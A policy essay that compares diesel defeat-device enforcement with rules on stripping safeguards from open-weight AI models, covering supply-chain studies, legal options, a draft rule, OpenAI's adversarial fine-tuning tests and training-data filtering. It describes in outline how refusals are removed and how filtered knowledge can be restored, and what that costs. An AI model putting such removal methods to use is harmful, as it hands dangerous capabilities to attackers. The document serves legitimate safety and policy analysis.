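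The software was also evidence because it made trucks with missing filters appear to run normally, which is unnecessary if a tune only adds power. In such investigations, EPA staff buy suspect products and measure a truck's exhaust with and without them. One test of a product can support a charge for every copy sold.

PPEI stopped selling the delete products in late 2019, after the EPA took action. In March 2022 the company and Willis pleaded guilty to criminal charges and settled the civil case, agreeing to pay $3.1 million in total. A judge later sentenced Willis to 10 months of home confinement, according to the Justice Department's *Louisiana Company and Its Owner Sentenced for Manufacturing and Selling Software*.

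The maximum civil penalty for 59,135 devices, at 2020 rates, would have been about $285 million. PPEI and Willis were charged $1.55 million, or $26 a device, because the EPA accepted that they could not pay more. Including the criminal fine, they paid at most the equivalent of about three months of the company's sales.

The settlement's other terms may have mattered more. PPEI had to stop selling 323 named products and anything similar, destroy its stock, end technical support, and tell its dealers and known customers that the products were illegal. It also could not sell the designs to another company. But action against a seller does little about products already sold. None of the terms the EPA lists required anyone to repair the modified trucks already on the road, which the agency expected to emit more than 100 million pounds of extra nitrogen oxides.

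### Sellers without a workshop

*Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026) describes a business that remotely disabled trucks' pollution monitoring software for up to $4,500 each. It took in $4.3 million in two years, which implies at least 950 trucks. The owner worked from home, so there was no garage to inspect, but hundreds of customers had paid for the service.

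A company is harder to pursue when it supplies the tool and other people write the illegal files. According to Sidley's *Second Circuit Clarifies Scope of Communications Decency Act Immunity* (2025), EZ Lynk sold an app, a cloud service for storing and sharing tunes, and a device that plugs into a vehicle. A district court dismissed the government's case under Section 230, a law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post.

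The Second Circuit reinstated the case, *United States v. EZ Lynk*, in August 2025. It held that the government had adequately alleged that the system was a defeat device and that EZ Lynk had "directly and materially contributed" to creating the delete tunes. The court did not decide whether the allegations were true. The ruling suggests that a toolmaker is at greater risk if it helps develop the illegal files than if it only carries them.

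### Criminal enforcement stops in 2026

In January 2026, the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to stop bringing criminal charges over defeat devices and to drop pending cases. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reports that this could affect more than a dozen prosecutions and over 20 investigations. The EPA's head of enforcement also told staff to stop criminal work on tampering with emissions software.

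The change followed an appeal by Tracy Coiteux, a repair shop owner convicted of tampering with onboard diagnostics, the system that monitors a vehicle's emission controls. Coiteux's lawyers argued that the Clean Air Act did not require anyone to maintain this system, so tampering with it could be only a civil offence. Career lawyers at the EPA disagreed, because Congress had wanted vehicles to meet emission standards in everyday use as well as when new. The government dismissed the case while the appeal was pending, according to Arnold & Porter's *Freedom to Fix* (2026), so the appeals court never settled the point.

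Defendants already convicted also benefited. In March 2026 a court ended the probation of Rudy's Performance Parts early and lifted its unpaid criminal fines, according to Sidley (2026), the company's law firm. President Trump pardoned nine Clean Air Act offenders in July, Reichley reports. ABC News' *Trump grants pardons, commutations to 63 individuals* (2026) lists Willis and Coiteux among those granted clemency on 3 December.

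Selling a defeat device is still illegal, and the EPA can still seek civil penalties. EPA (2026) states that the agency's new repair guidance, issued on 1 July, does "not change the law". State laws remain in force. But Aftermarket Intel's *Trump directs EPA to protect right to repair personal vehicles* reports that the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, has said the agency will not go after people who are fixing their own vehicles.

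The EPA had made these devices a priority during Trump's first term, and criminal prosecutions increased, so both policies came under the same president and the same statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) calls the decision an "about-face". A later administration could reverse it just as quickly. Pursuing a few hundred sellers is efficient, but it gives a few federal officials control of most of the enforcement, and they can end much of it with a memo.

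### Inspecting the vehicles in Europe

European countries rely more on inspecting vehicles. Owners must bring their cars to a test centre at regular intervals and repair any that fail. The inspector only has to detect that a part is missing, which avoids the difficult step of proving who removed it or why.

Reading a car's fault codes doesn't reveal a delete tune, because the tune suppresses them. Counting the particles in the exhaust works better. A diesel's filter normally traps nearly all of them, so the count rises sharply if someone has removed the filter. Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands already count particles from diesels at periodic inspections.

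Nitrogen oxides are harder to check at a test centre. According to the Council of the EU, several governments negotiating new EU inspection rules doubted that a method proven in the laboratory would work at thousands of centres. They also objected to counting particles from petrol cars before a suitable method existed. A European Parliament committee supported adding both measurements but would let each country decide whether to use them (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers back cross-border roadworthiness car certificates*). In May 2026 the full Parliament voted by 369 to 126, with 84 abstentions, to open talks with the Council (European Parliament, *Periodic vehicle checks*, 2026).

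Owners know the date of a periodic test and can refit the filter for it, which they cannot do for an unannounced roadside check. Under the Parliament's plan, officials would screen vehicles at the roadside and send likely high emitters for a technical inspection, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs seek stricter vehicle checks, greenlight roadside emissions screening* (2026). Wawryszuk reports for Trans.info that the European Transport Safety Council objects that countries could replace physical checks with remote measurement for up to 20% of vans, even though remote measurement cannot detect bad brakes.

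Europe's method depends on vehicles having registration plates and using public roads. An altered AI model that its owner keeps private has no equivalent of either, so the method would work only for models that someone publishes or offers as a service.

### Repairs, breakdowns and racing

Owners and independent garages complain that anti-tampering rules get in the way of honest repairs. Manufacturers have sometimes been unsure whether sharing diagnostic tools would count as enabling tampering, and owners have had to travel long distances to an authorised dealer. The EPA replies that manufacturers must supply repair information and tools on reasonable terms, and that a mechanic may temporarily override an emissions control to repair it.

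The vehicle must be back in its approved configuration before it returns to use. Since 1974 the agency has also allowed other repairs and replacement parts if the person has a "reasonable basis", such as a test result, for believing that they will not worsen emissions. Arnold & Porter point out that the agency's 2020 policy excludes diagnostic systems from this allowance. A ban on safeguard removal could make a similar exception for researchers who temporarily remove a model's safeguards to test it, although confirming that they had deleted every copy of the altered model would be much harder than inspecting a repaired truck.

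A second complaint concerns reliability. Many diesels inject a fluid into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, and their software cuts engine power if the fluid runs out or the system develops a fault. A broken sensor can therefore disable an otherwise working truck. In July 2026 the EPA proposed to end these power cuts, which *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule* (Wolfe, 2026) calls troublesome.

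Eight environmental groups replied that the power cuts are the main reason drivers keep the system working. NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) estimates that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, they would emit an extra 2.4 to 4.3 million tons of nitrogen oxides by 2055. The 2% is an assumption rather than a prediction of how drivers would behave. About half of the trucks in the EPA's 2020 study were three years old or younger when their owners altered them, so worn-out parts are unlikely to be the main reason for delete tunes, though breakdowns surely push some owners towards them.

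Sellers have also argued that their products are for racing. Willis (2025) told Congress that PPEI began by tuning vehicles for racing. Many companies labelled their parts "off-road-use only". Courts still imposed penalties of up to seven figures on some of them, according to The Drive's *Feds Won't Pursue Criminal Charges Against Tuners for OBDII Tampering Anymore* (2026). Liability under the statute depends on what the seller knew or should have known, and a label is weak evidence of that when the company sells tens of thousands of tunes for ordinary pickups. Some customers do only race, and a ban on sales burdens them, but an exemption based on the label alone would also cover everyone else.

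### Sellers a court can reach

The American strategy worked best against companies like PPEI, which had to advertise to find customers and kept sales records. PPEI also had an owner, a bank balance and an address in the United States, so a court could order it to stop. The EPA acknowledges that other parts of the industry operate secretly and that their business records do not show all their sales. A seller abroad who takes untraceable payments would be even harder to stop.

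The locks on delete tunes also helped enforcement, because each tune normally works on only one truck, so every additional truck requires another sale and leaves another record. By contrast, someone who removes the safeguards from an AI model can give the file away, and anyone who downloads it can copy it again without paying or asking its maker.

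## Choosing whom a ban on safeguard removal should bind

One person can remove a model's safeguards, but others usually compress the modified model, host it and build services on it before many people use it. A ban could bind any of these people, or the developer who released the original model. Since most modified models are free, a regulator has to look beyond sellers to the other people who help spread them.

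### How modified models spread

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a September 2026 study by the firm 10a Labs, divides the supply chain into stages. A producer alters a model's weights and uploads the result. Redistributors compress it to run on ordinary computers, then upload their own copies. Programmers build applications on those copies, often installing them with one command from a separate registry.

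The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 words and phrases, including Chinese and Japanese ones, that suggest a model has lost its safeguards. They also went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. This gave them 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026. An AI model sorted the candidates and rejected 30% as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies for each original.

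At least 1,055 accounts had produced the originals, and 61% of those accounts had published only one. At least 1,011 accounts had made copies, but three of them had made 52% of the copies. Two of those three describe themselves as part of the same team, so only two operations may have made about half the copies.

The study concludes that redistribution is the step in the chain with the fewest participants. That is true now, but compressing a model is routine work that others could take over. The second-largest redistributor's account, which had published 936 copies, is no longer on Hugging Face. The study reports that copies persist elsewhere but does not count them, so it is unclear how much harder those models became to find.

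The researchers also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that used or recommended a modified model. They classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 75%, many of which were general chatbots or tools for processing documents, could serve lawful or harmful ends. GitHub users had bookmarked the applications only about seven times each on average, so many may have few users.

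All these figures depend on a single pass by an AI classifier, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. The larger limitation is that the keyword search finds only models whose makers advertise what they have done, so it misses unlabelled uploads, private copies and anything on other hosts. A ban would probably make labels rarer, which would make the method less useful.

### An earlier count of 11,598

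Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, counted 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face with a method that depends less on labels. They mapped 17,104 models, recording which models and data each was built from. Using 1,218 known uncensored models and some labelled datasets, they trained software to infer the status of the rest. For example, one model's description did not mention safeguards but listed training data known to be toxic.

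They tested 84 of the 11,598 models and confirmed that all 84 were uncensored. That result is still compatible with an error rate of about 3.5%, or 400 models. It also doesn't measure how many uncensored models the software missed.

The total is more than three times 3,471 mainly because it covers more kinds of model. Lin and colleagues included compressed copies and merged models, which the later study counted separately. They also included models that never had safeguards. The most popular one in their count, with over 19 million downloads, was an ordinary base model that its developer released without safeguards, so a ban on removing them would not apply to it.

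Adding the copies and merged models to the later study's originals gives 12,182, which is close to 11,598. The totals agree mostly by coincidence, because the two studies used different definitions and the later one covered months of rapid growth. For a regulator, 3,471 is the better estimate of how many openly labelled removals had taken place on one site. Neither number includes models that people modified but did not publish.

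### Seven possible targets

| Target | How many | Can investigators identify them? | Evidence they leave | Lawful activity at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who modifies | At least 1,055 public accounts, and an unknown number of private individuals | Sometimes, through a host's account records | The uploaded file and its description | Research, fiction, adapting models for work |
| Toolmaker | Few widely used tools | Often, if the code is public | Code, instructions, advertising | Research into how refusals work |
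| Redistributor | At least 1,011 accounts, three of which made 52% of copies | Often | Uploads and users' requests | Compressing ordinary models |
| Host | One dominant site and several other large ones | Yes | Files, account details, download records | Sharing about 2 million models |
| Business that deploys the model | At least 52 web services in 2025 | Usually, if it takes payment | The service's answers, payments, contracts | Adult fiction, security testing |
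| Original developer | About two dozen major organisations | Yes | The original weights and safety tests | Releasing open models at all |
| Provider of computing power | Many companies, besides people's own machines | Companies, yes | Customer and usage records | Confidential training by all customers |

The person who removes the safeguards is the most obvious target and the hardest to control. Even among public producers, most have published one model and may never publish another. A regulator could concentrate on the 22 accounts that made 31% of the originals, but new producers need little skill to replace those who stop.

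One free tool, released in late 2025, reduced the work of removing safeguards to a single command. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, producers published about 89 original models a month before the tool appeared and about 338 a month afterwards. In early 2026 the tool accounted for 54% of new originals. People could keep using it even if a ban bound its author, because the code is public and anyone can keep a copy. Without the tool's share, the other 46% would still come to about 155 models a month, more than the total before the tool existed. Some of those may also have been made with the tool, since a fifth of all originals carry no sign of how their makers produced them.

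The number of new applications built on modified models was also rising before the tool came out. Programmers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and at least 140 a month by late 2025, and the study links the rise to the registry that made models easy to install. Applications using language models were probably becoming more common anyway, but the timing suggests that ease of access matters more than the number of modified models available, which is a reason to regulate distribution before tools.

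Providers of computing power are unlikely to notice safeguard removal. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a model with 70 billion weights using less than $200 of computing. A job that small looks like any other fine-tuning. To recognise it, the provider would have to read its customers' training data, including hospitals' and banks', and a customer could avoid the check by using a home computer. Capability unlocking may take much more training, so a duty on computing providers could be more useful for detecting it.

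The original developers are much easier to find. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading open language models from some two dozen organisations. But more than half of those organisations are based in China, so American or European regulators could reach many of them only when they do business in those markets. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a developer's internal controls also do not extend to people who alter or host the model after release. A developer can still help by publishing the information inspectors need to compare a modified copy with the original.

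Hosts are in a better position because they hold the files and can stop downloads. Hugging Face does not check for uncensored models before publication and acts only when users report them, according to Lin and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that the main obstacle to tracing models is persuading distribution platforms to build in the tools for it. A duty on hosts would mostly burden lawful users, since any scanner that checks 2 million models will raise many false alarms.

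Redistributors are few enough to contact individually, but they differ in what they know. One of the three largest selected models by looking for words associated with missing safeguards. Another appears to convert almost anything, since the study counted only 364 of its more than 26,000 published models as modified. A law that punished every redistributor of a modified model would treat the two alike, and might also discourage the ordinary compression that lets people run models on laptops. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes such intermediaries as a fundamental new layer between developers and users.

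Businesses are the easiest to investigate. Lin and colleagues found 188 web applications in seven directories of AI products, and 52 of them relied on uncensored models. One reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. An inspector can buy a subscription, ask questions and follow the payments. Businesses may also supply the public indirectly. One company in the 2026 study commissioned a modified model from a prolific producer, and redistributors then published 73 further versions of it. A contract to commission such a model is good evidence of purpose.

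A ban would probably work best against hosts, businesses and those redistributors who know what they are distributing. Private modification could stay legal unless the person intends serious harm, because a law that almost nobody can enforce would mainly burden the people who obey it.

### What existing rules would catch

A developer can forbid safeguard removal in a model's licence, but most popular models have permissive licences with no such term. People also breach restrictive licences. Lin and colleagues found that uncensored web applications were breaching the licences of at least 25.5% of the open models they used. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open models despite an explicit prohibition. Normally only the licensor can sue over a breach, and a developer has little to gain from suing an anonymous uploader who has no money.

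A host can delete a model or close an account without going to court, so it can act faster. But its policy applies only to its own site. Of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues identified on Hugging Face, 33% had spread to five other leading platforms.

Under the EU's AI Act, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a modification as significant if it takes more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. The Commission chose a high threshold to spare ordinary fine-tuners from paperwork.

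Removing safeguards takes far less computing power than the threshold of one-third of that used for the original training. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion word fragments, so the threshold corresponds to 5 trillion. A modifier who trains the same model ten times over on 100 examples of 500 fragments each processes 500,000 fragments. Computing power is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so the modifier uses about one ten-millionth of the threshold. Editing the model directly uses even less.

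Lawyers at Technology's Legal Edge say they have seen even modest fine-tuning quickly change what a model can do, so computing power is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. The guidelines are not legally binding, and a court could read the Act differently. Even a modifier who crossed the computing threshold, though, would mainly have to document the changes and the new training data. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, but a person who openly published a model without safeguards could comply fully with these particular duties.

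A newer part of the Act comes closer to a ban. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prohibits certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

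A provider breaks the rule by supplying a system that is intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards. A business or other organisation that uses the system breaks the rule only if its purpose is to produce the material. The rule would therefore cover a company that strips an image model's safeguards to sell fake nudes, but not one that strips a text model's refusals about weapons.

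The wording's meaning for the original developer is less clear. If a stranger can remove the safeguards with one command, a prosecutor might argue that the modification is not technically significant. The developer would reply that altering billions of weights is significant, however easy the software makes it. Lawmakers could avoid this argument in a wider ban if they defined the modification by its effect on the model's answers.

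Britain has written a criminal offence that covers modified models directly. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will make it illegal to make, adapt, possess or supply a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so a file of weights should qualify. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. As of July 2026, ministers had not set a date for the offence to come into force.

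The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that AI-generated child sexual abuse images were already illegal, but the fine-tuned models that produce them were not. It says the new offence targets people who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers.

Several parts of the offence would be useful in a wider ban:

- Someone accused of possessing or supplying a model has a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was.
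- A host commits no offence by storing a user's file if it did not know what the file was and promptly removed it on finding out.
- Company directors and managers are personally liable if they consented to the offence.

Because possession is illegal, police who find such a model on a computer while investigating something else can bring a charge without proving who made it. This is reasonable for a tool with almost no lawful use, but it would be much harsher for a text model without refusals, which its owner might want for help writing a novel. The accused also has to prove ignorance, which could be hard for someone running an account that automatically converts thousands of models.

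### Objections to restricting modified models

Safety researchers also remove safeguards, and the UK AI Security Institute recommends testing open models for the worst case, including after hostile fine-tuning, before deciding whether to release them. Britain's new law lets ministers authorise organisations to possess otherwise illegal image generators for testing, but a similar licensing system for all modified text models would favour large laboratories over students and independent researchers. It would be simpler to allow private research without permission and restrict only public release. Researchers who want to share a modified model so that others can check their results would still need a controlled way to do it.

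Other people remove refusals because the original model is too cautious. They may write crime fiction, analyse extremist documents or test their own company's computer security. In the 2026 study, 75% of applications had ambiguous purposes, which suggests that a general ban would affect a lot of lawful work. Lawmakers could limit the ban to safeguards against the gravest harms. But direct editing often weakens a model's refusals on every subject, so a novelist who wants violent scenes may also end up with a model that discusses weapons.

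A better approach is to exempt weaker models, which can provide little dangerous information. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, so a ban limited to the most capable models might leave most users unaffected. The exemption should depend on tested capability rather than size, since small models are improving too.

A ban on publishing weights also raises questions of free expression. Some American courts have treated computer code as protected speech, and people use uncensored models to write about subjects the original developers chose to avoid. EU lawmakers defended their prohibition on intimate images as closely tailored, because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people without their consent. A ban on every model that refuses less often than its parent would be much harder to defend as closely tailored.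 A rule limited to specific, tested help with weapons would be easier to defend.

Foreign hosts are a more practical difficulty. Casper and colleagues note that open models often pass through many stages of modification in several jurisdictions. If one country forces a model off its largest platform, users can download it from a host abroad. Regulators could still make modified models less convenient to get. In the 2026 study, 43% of applications mentioned the registry with one-command installation, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. Removing a model from both would discourage some casual users, but committed users could still get it from any remaining host.

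A ban also cannot recall copies that people already have. The UK AI Security Institute accepts that a released model cannot be rolled back, but says that stopping downloads can slow its spread. Old copies also become less attractive as better models appear. But a model that could help with a weapon this year could still do so in ten years. The case for a ban is therefore strongest for future models, which redistributors have not yet copied.

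*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that restricting open models leaves a similar weakness in closed ones, since many companies let customers fine-tune their models online, and researchers have removed refusals that way. But the company running the service can read the training data, test the result, close the account and repair the model for everyone. No one has that control over downloaded weights, so the two cases call for different rules, and the weakness of closed models doesn't justify ignoring open ones.

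The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. Controls on publication would mainly affect people who would use a model already stripped of its safeguards but would not strip one themselves. Tools that remove safeguards with a single command are making that group smaller.

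### A narrow draft rule

These objections point towards a rule that covers few models, concentrates on public supply and punishes people only for what they knew or intended. It could have six parts:

1. **Listed models.** The regulator lists an open-weight model if tests show that a copy without refusals could substantially help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out destructive cyberattacks.
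2. **Public supply.** Nobody may publish a modified version of a listed model, or offer it as a service, if they know or have good reason to believe that the modification removed its safeguards against those harms.
3. **Dangerous new skills.** The same prohibition applies to any model that reaches the listing standard because someone has trained it further.
4. **Hosts.** A host that receives a notice from the regulator must remove the named model and any copies it can match, and keep the uploader's account records. The uploader may appeal.
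5. **Harmful intent.** Nobody may modify or possess a model of either kind in order to cause those harms or help others cause them.
6. **Exceptions.** Private research and other private uses are lawful without that intent. Researchers may share modified models through an approved system that records who has access. A business may run a modified model if it keeps the weights private and its own filters block the same harms.

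As before, a large fall in refusals would justify an investigation, and guilt would depend on what the publisher knew. With a published list, users would know which models need care, and hosts could limit their checks to the descendants of perhaps a few dozen models.

The regulator would need time to test each new model before adding it to the list, and redistributors could copy a modified version in the meantime. Testing models before release would avoid this if their developers cooperate. Malicious users could also use the list to find models worth altering, although published test scores already give them a good idea.

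### Four test cases

A hobbyist who strips the refusals from a small, unlisted model to write horror stories does not break the rule, even by uploading the result. Doing the same to a listed model is also lawful if the hobbyist keeps it at home. Publishing the listed model under the label "uncensored" would break the rule, and the label would be good evidence. Without a label, the regulator would have to find the model through a scan or a complaint, then prove that the hobbyist knew what the editing had done. For a first offence, the regulator might only have the file removed.

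A redistributor runs a program that compresses thousands of models a month, including an unlabelled version of a listed model with its safeguards removed. The redistributor has broken no rule yet. When a notice arrives, the host must take down that copy and any that match it. If the redistributor publishes the same model again, or picks models by searching for "uncensored", a court could find that it had good reason to believe the safeguards were missing. A redistributor abroad could ignore the rule and move to another host. The rule would then reduce access on the main platforms but not remove the model from the internet.

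A company fine-tunes a listed model on medical questions and unintentionally weakens its refusals. It can offer the model as a chatbot if its filters work. If it publishes the weights, the draft rule may fail, because a company that never tests its model may truthfully say it did not know about the damage. The rule therefore needs a seventh part requiring any business that publishes a modified version of a listed model to test it first and keep the results. The company could then repair the refusals before release. Extending this duty to individuals would be fairer if the regulator offered a free test, since a hobbyist cannot be expected to maintain a bank of questions about weapons.

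**A covert group** downloads a listed model, removes its refusals on its own computer and uses it to plan an attack. The group has broken the fifth part of the rule, but it publishes nothing, so no host or redistributor sees the modified model. If police learned of the plan some other way, the modified model might support an additional charge. Taking modified copies off public sites would barely hinder the group, which started from the lawful original and needed only free software to alter it. The developer had the best chance to make that alteration harder, before it released the weights.

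## Making safeguards harder to remove before release

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, a regulator knows who controls them and can demand tests, changes or a delay. Vehicle regulators similarly require on-road tests and software declarations before a car goes on sale. After the weights are published, copies spread to people the regulator may never identify.

The regulator could require the developer to test a modified copy, leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to resist tampering, or withhold the weights. Some of these measures work better against refusal removal, and others against capability unlocking.

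### Testing a copy without its safeguards

Developers usually test only the version they plan to release, and the results are a poor guide to what the model could do once someone has removed its refusals.

Dombrowski and colleagues, whose score multiplies a model's knowledge by its compliance, call the rise in that score after safeguard removal the safety gap:

$$\text{safety gap} = K_{\text{after}}\,C_{\text{after}} - K_{\text{before}}\,C_{\text{before}},$$

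where $K$ is the model's knowledge score and $C$ is its compliance rate.

In Meta's Llama 3 family, the smallest model, with 1 billion weights, scored about 55% on knowledge of relevant biology, and the largest, with 405 billion, scored about 85%. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95% but barely changed what the models knew.

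If compliance rises from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model, the gap is 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.50 for the smallest and 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.77 for the largest. A regulator who tested only the original versions would get scores of 0.03 and 0.04, and might conclude that the two models were about equally safe.

The score is only a rough guide to danger. Each knowledge question has four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing but complied with 95% of requests would still score about 0.24 by guessing. The questions also test harmless substitutes for real weapons knowledge, because publishing the real answers would be dangerous.

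How much a model's quality suffers when its safeguards are removed also depends on the method. Fine-tuning away the refusals typically made the Llama models' answers to ordinary questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, while direct editing had little effect on quality. A regulator should therefore require tests with more than one removal method and judge the original model by the most capable model that results.

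### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The safety gap measures the capabilities exposed by removing a model's refusals, but not capabilities an attacker could add. OpenAI examined both before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the company's "High" level of risk, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful extra help to create known threats.

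In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested an open-weight model by playing the part of an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first reduced the model's refusals to nearly zero without harming its general ability. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, on 264 practice hacking challenges.

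The released model scored zero on detailed questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. The modified version beat the estimated expert score of 20%, but did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had already rated its closed model o3 below High. On the company's four biology tests, the modified version scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three.

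The cybersecurity training achieved little. The original model had never refused the exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. Every model, including o3, failed all the simulated network attacks unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field, and the company released the original.

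In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind. The test is a good starting point for a legal requirement, although Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses that could have made the model look safer than it was. Their training data was limited and their tools were fairly simple. They also did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, though a determined attacker might try to.

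Another weakness had the opposite effect. They compared their modified model with rival open models that nobody had modified for the test, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss would add. Even so, on most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss.

That comparison is a reasonable way to judge one release, but it works poorly for a long series of them. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every one can pass while open models as a whole reach the High level. A regulator therefore needs a fixed threshold as well. It should also choose the testers, because OpenAI designed most of the tests and decided for itself whether to release the model. The UK AI Security Institute considers audits with full access to the model and careful selection of training data the two most important measures for open-weight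 releases.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering the training data could keep a model from learning that knowledge. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data.

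The filter worked in stages:

1. An AI model compiled a list of specialist terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to biological threats.
2. The filter flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms.
3. The stricter version removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for the final stage. In that final stage, the milder version used a second AI model to rescue flagged documents that seemed harmless.

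Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training and did not noticeably harm the models' general knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on threat-related biology without showing them the answer choices, the filtered models did no better than chance.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on about 300 million word fragments of relevant text. The models substantially resisted this for as many as 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Other researchers have usually undone defences added after training within a few hundred steps, and O'Brien and colleagues put the improvement at more than tenfold.

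Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the later defences. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents is therefore unlikely to make it dangerous by accident.

The models in the study were small and less capable overall than other open models of their size. O'Brien and colleagues also measured knowledge mainly with multiple-choice questions, which can be easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but the remaining questions don't measure whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

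### What it costs to put the knowledge back

A weak defence may still be weak after a tenfold improvement. The fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two powerful processors, which would cost about $170 at the $5 per processor-hour assumed in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). That study removed viral proteins from the training data of models that analyse proteins. The filtering made the models worse at viral proteins without harming their performance on other proteins, but a single attempt to reverse it cost only about $50.

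O'Brien and colleagues think that data would be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The material they used for their attack came from a project that had spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and actually dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. This could stop an amateur working alone, but once somebody had assembled the data, they could share it as easily as a modified model.

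The computing cost is also likely to fall. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost of the attack in *Deep Ignorance* at about $200. It estimates that better hardware makes a given amount of computing 1.4 times cheaper each year. If more efficient training methods continue to improve at their recent rate, the total cost falls by a factor of 4.2 a year. For undoing a safeguard to still cost $10,000 in three years, it would have to cost this much today:

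$$10{,}000 \times 1.4^3 \approx \$27{,}000 \quad\text{or}\quad 10{,}000 \times 4.2^3 \approx \$740{,}000.$$

The most capable models are far larger than those in the study, which might make restoring the knowledge more expensive. If the cost rose in proportion to size, it would be $20,000 for a model with 700 billion weights, instead of $200. After three years, that would fall to about $7,300 at the slower rate or $270 at the faster one. But larger models often learn from fewer examples, so the cost might not rise in proportion. The $200 is also the price of one set of attacks, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of full recovery.

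Developers may be able to improve on filtering training data by also suppressing the unwanted knowledge during training. When Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did both in *DETER*, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model as with filtering alone. The study used medical text as a stand-in for dangerous material and a model with only 1 billion weights.

### What filtering cannot prevent

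A model can use information in its prompt that it never learned during training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a research summary containing the answer with each question. The filtered models did well when given these summaries. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts how a model processes harmful material, made them worse at using the summaries. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

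This weakness may be less serious than it sounds, because someone who can find the right document could read it themselves. But a model that can search the web and combine many documents could still save an amateur a lot of work. Casper and colleagues note that nobody seems to have tested how much worse a model without the relevant knowledge is at this than a model with it.

Filtering training data seems to work well against precise scientific knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents. It has worked much less well against general behaviour, such as abusive language or willingness to comply with harmful requests, so it is mainly a defence against capability unlocking.

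In some subjects, harmful knowledge is difficult to separate from useful knowledge. Network defenders need to know much of what attackers know, so removing that material could make a model useless for lawful security work. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that developers of closed models could offer a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. An open-weight developer could similarly publish the filtered weights and offer the full model only as an online service.

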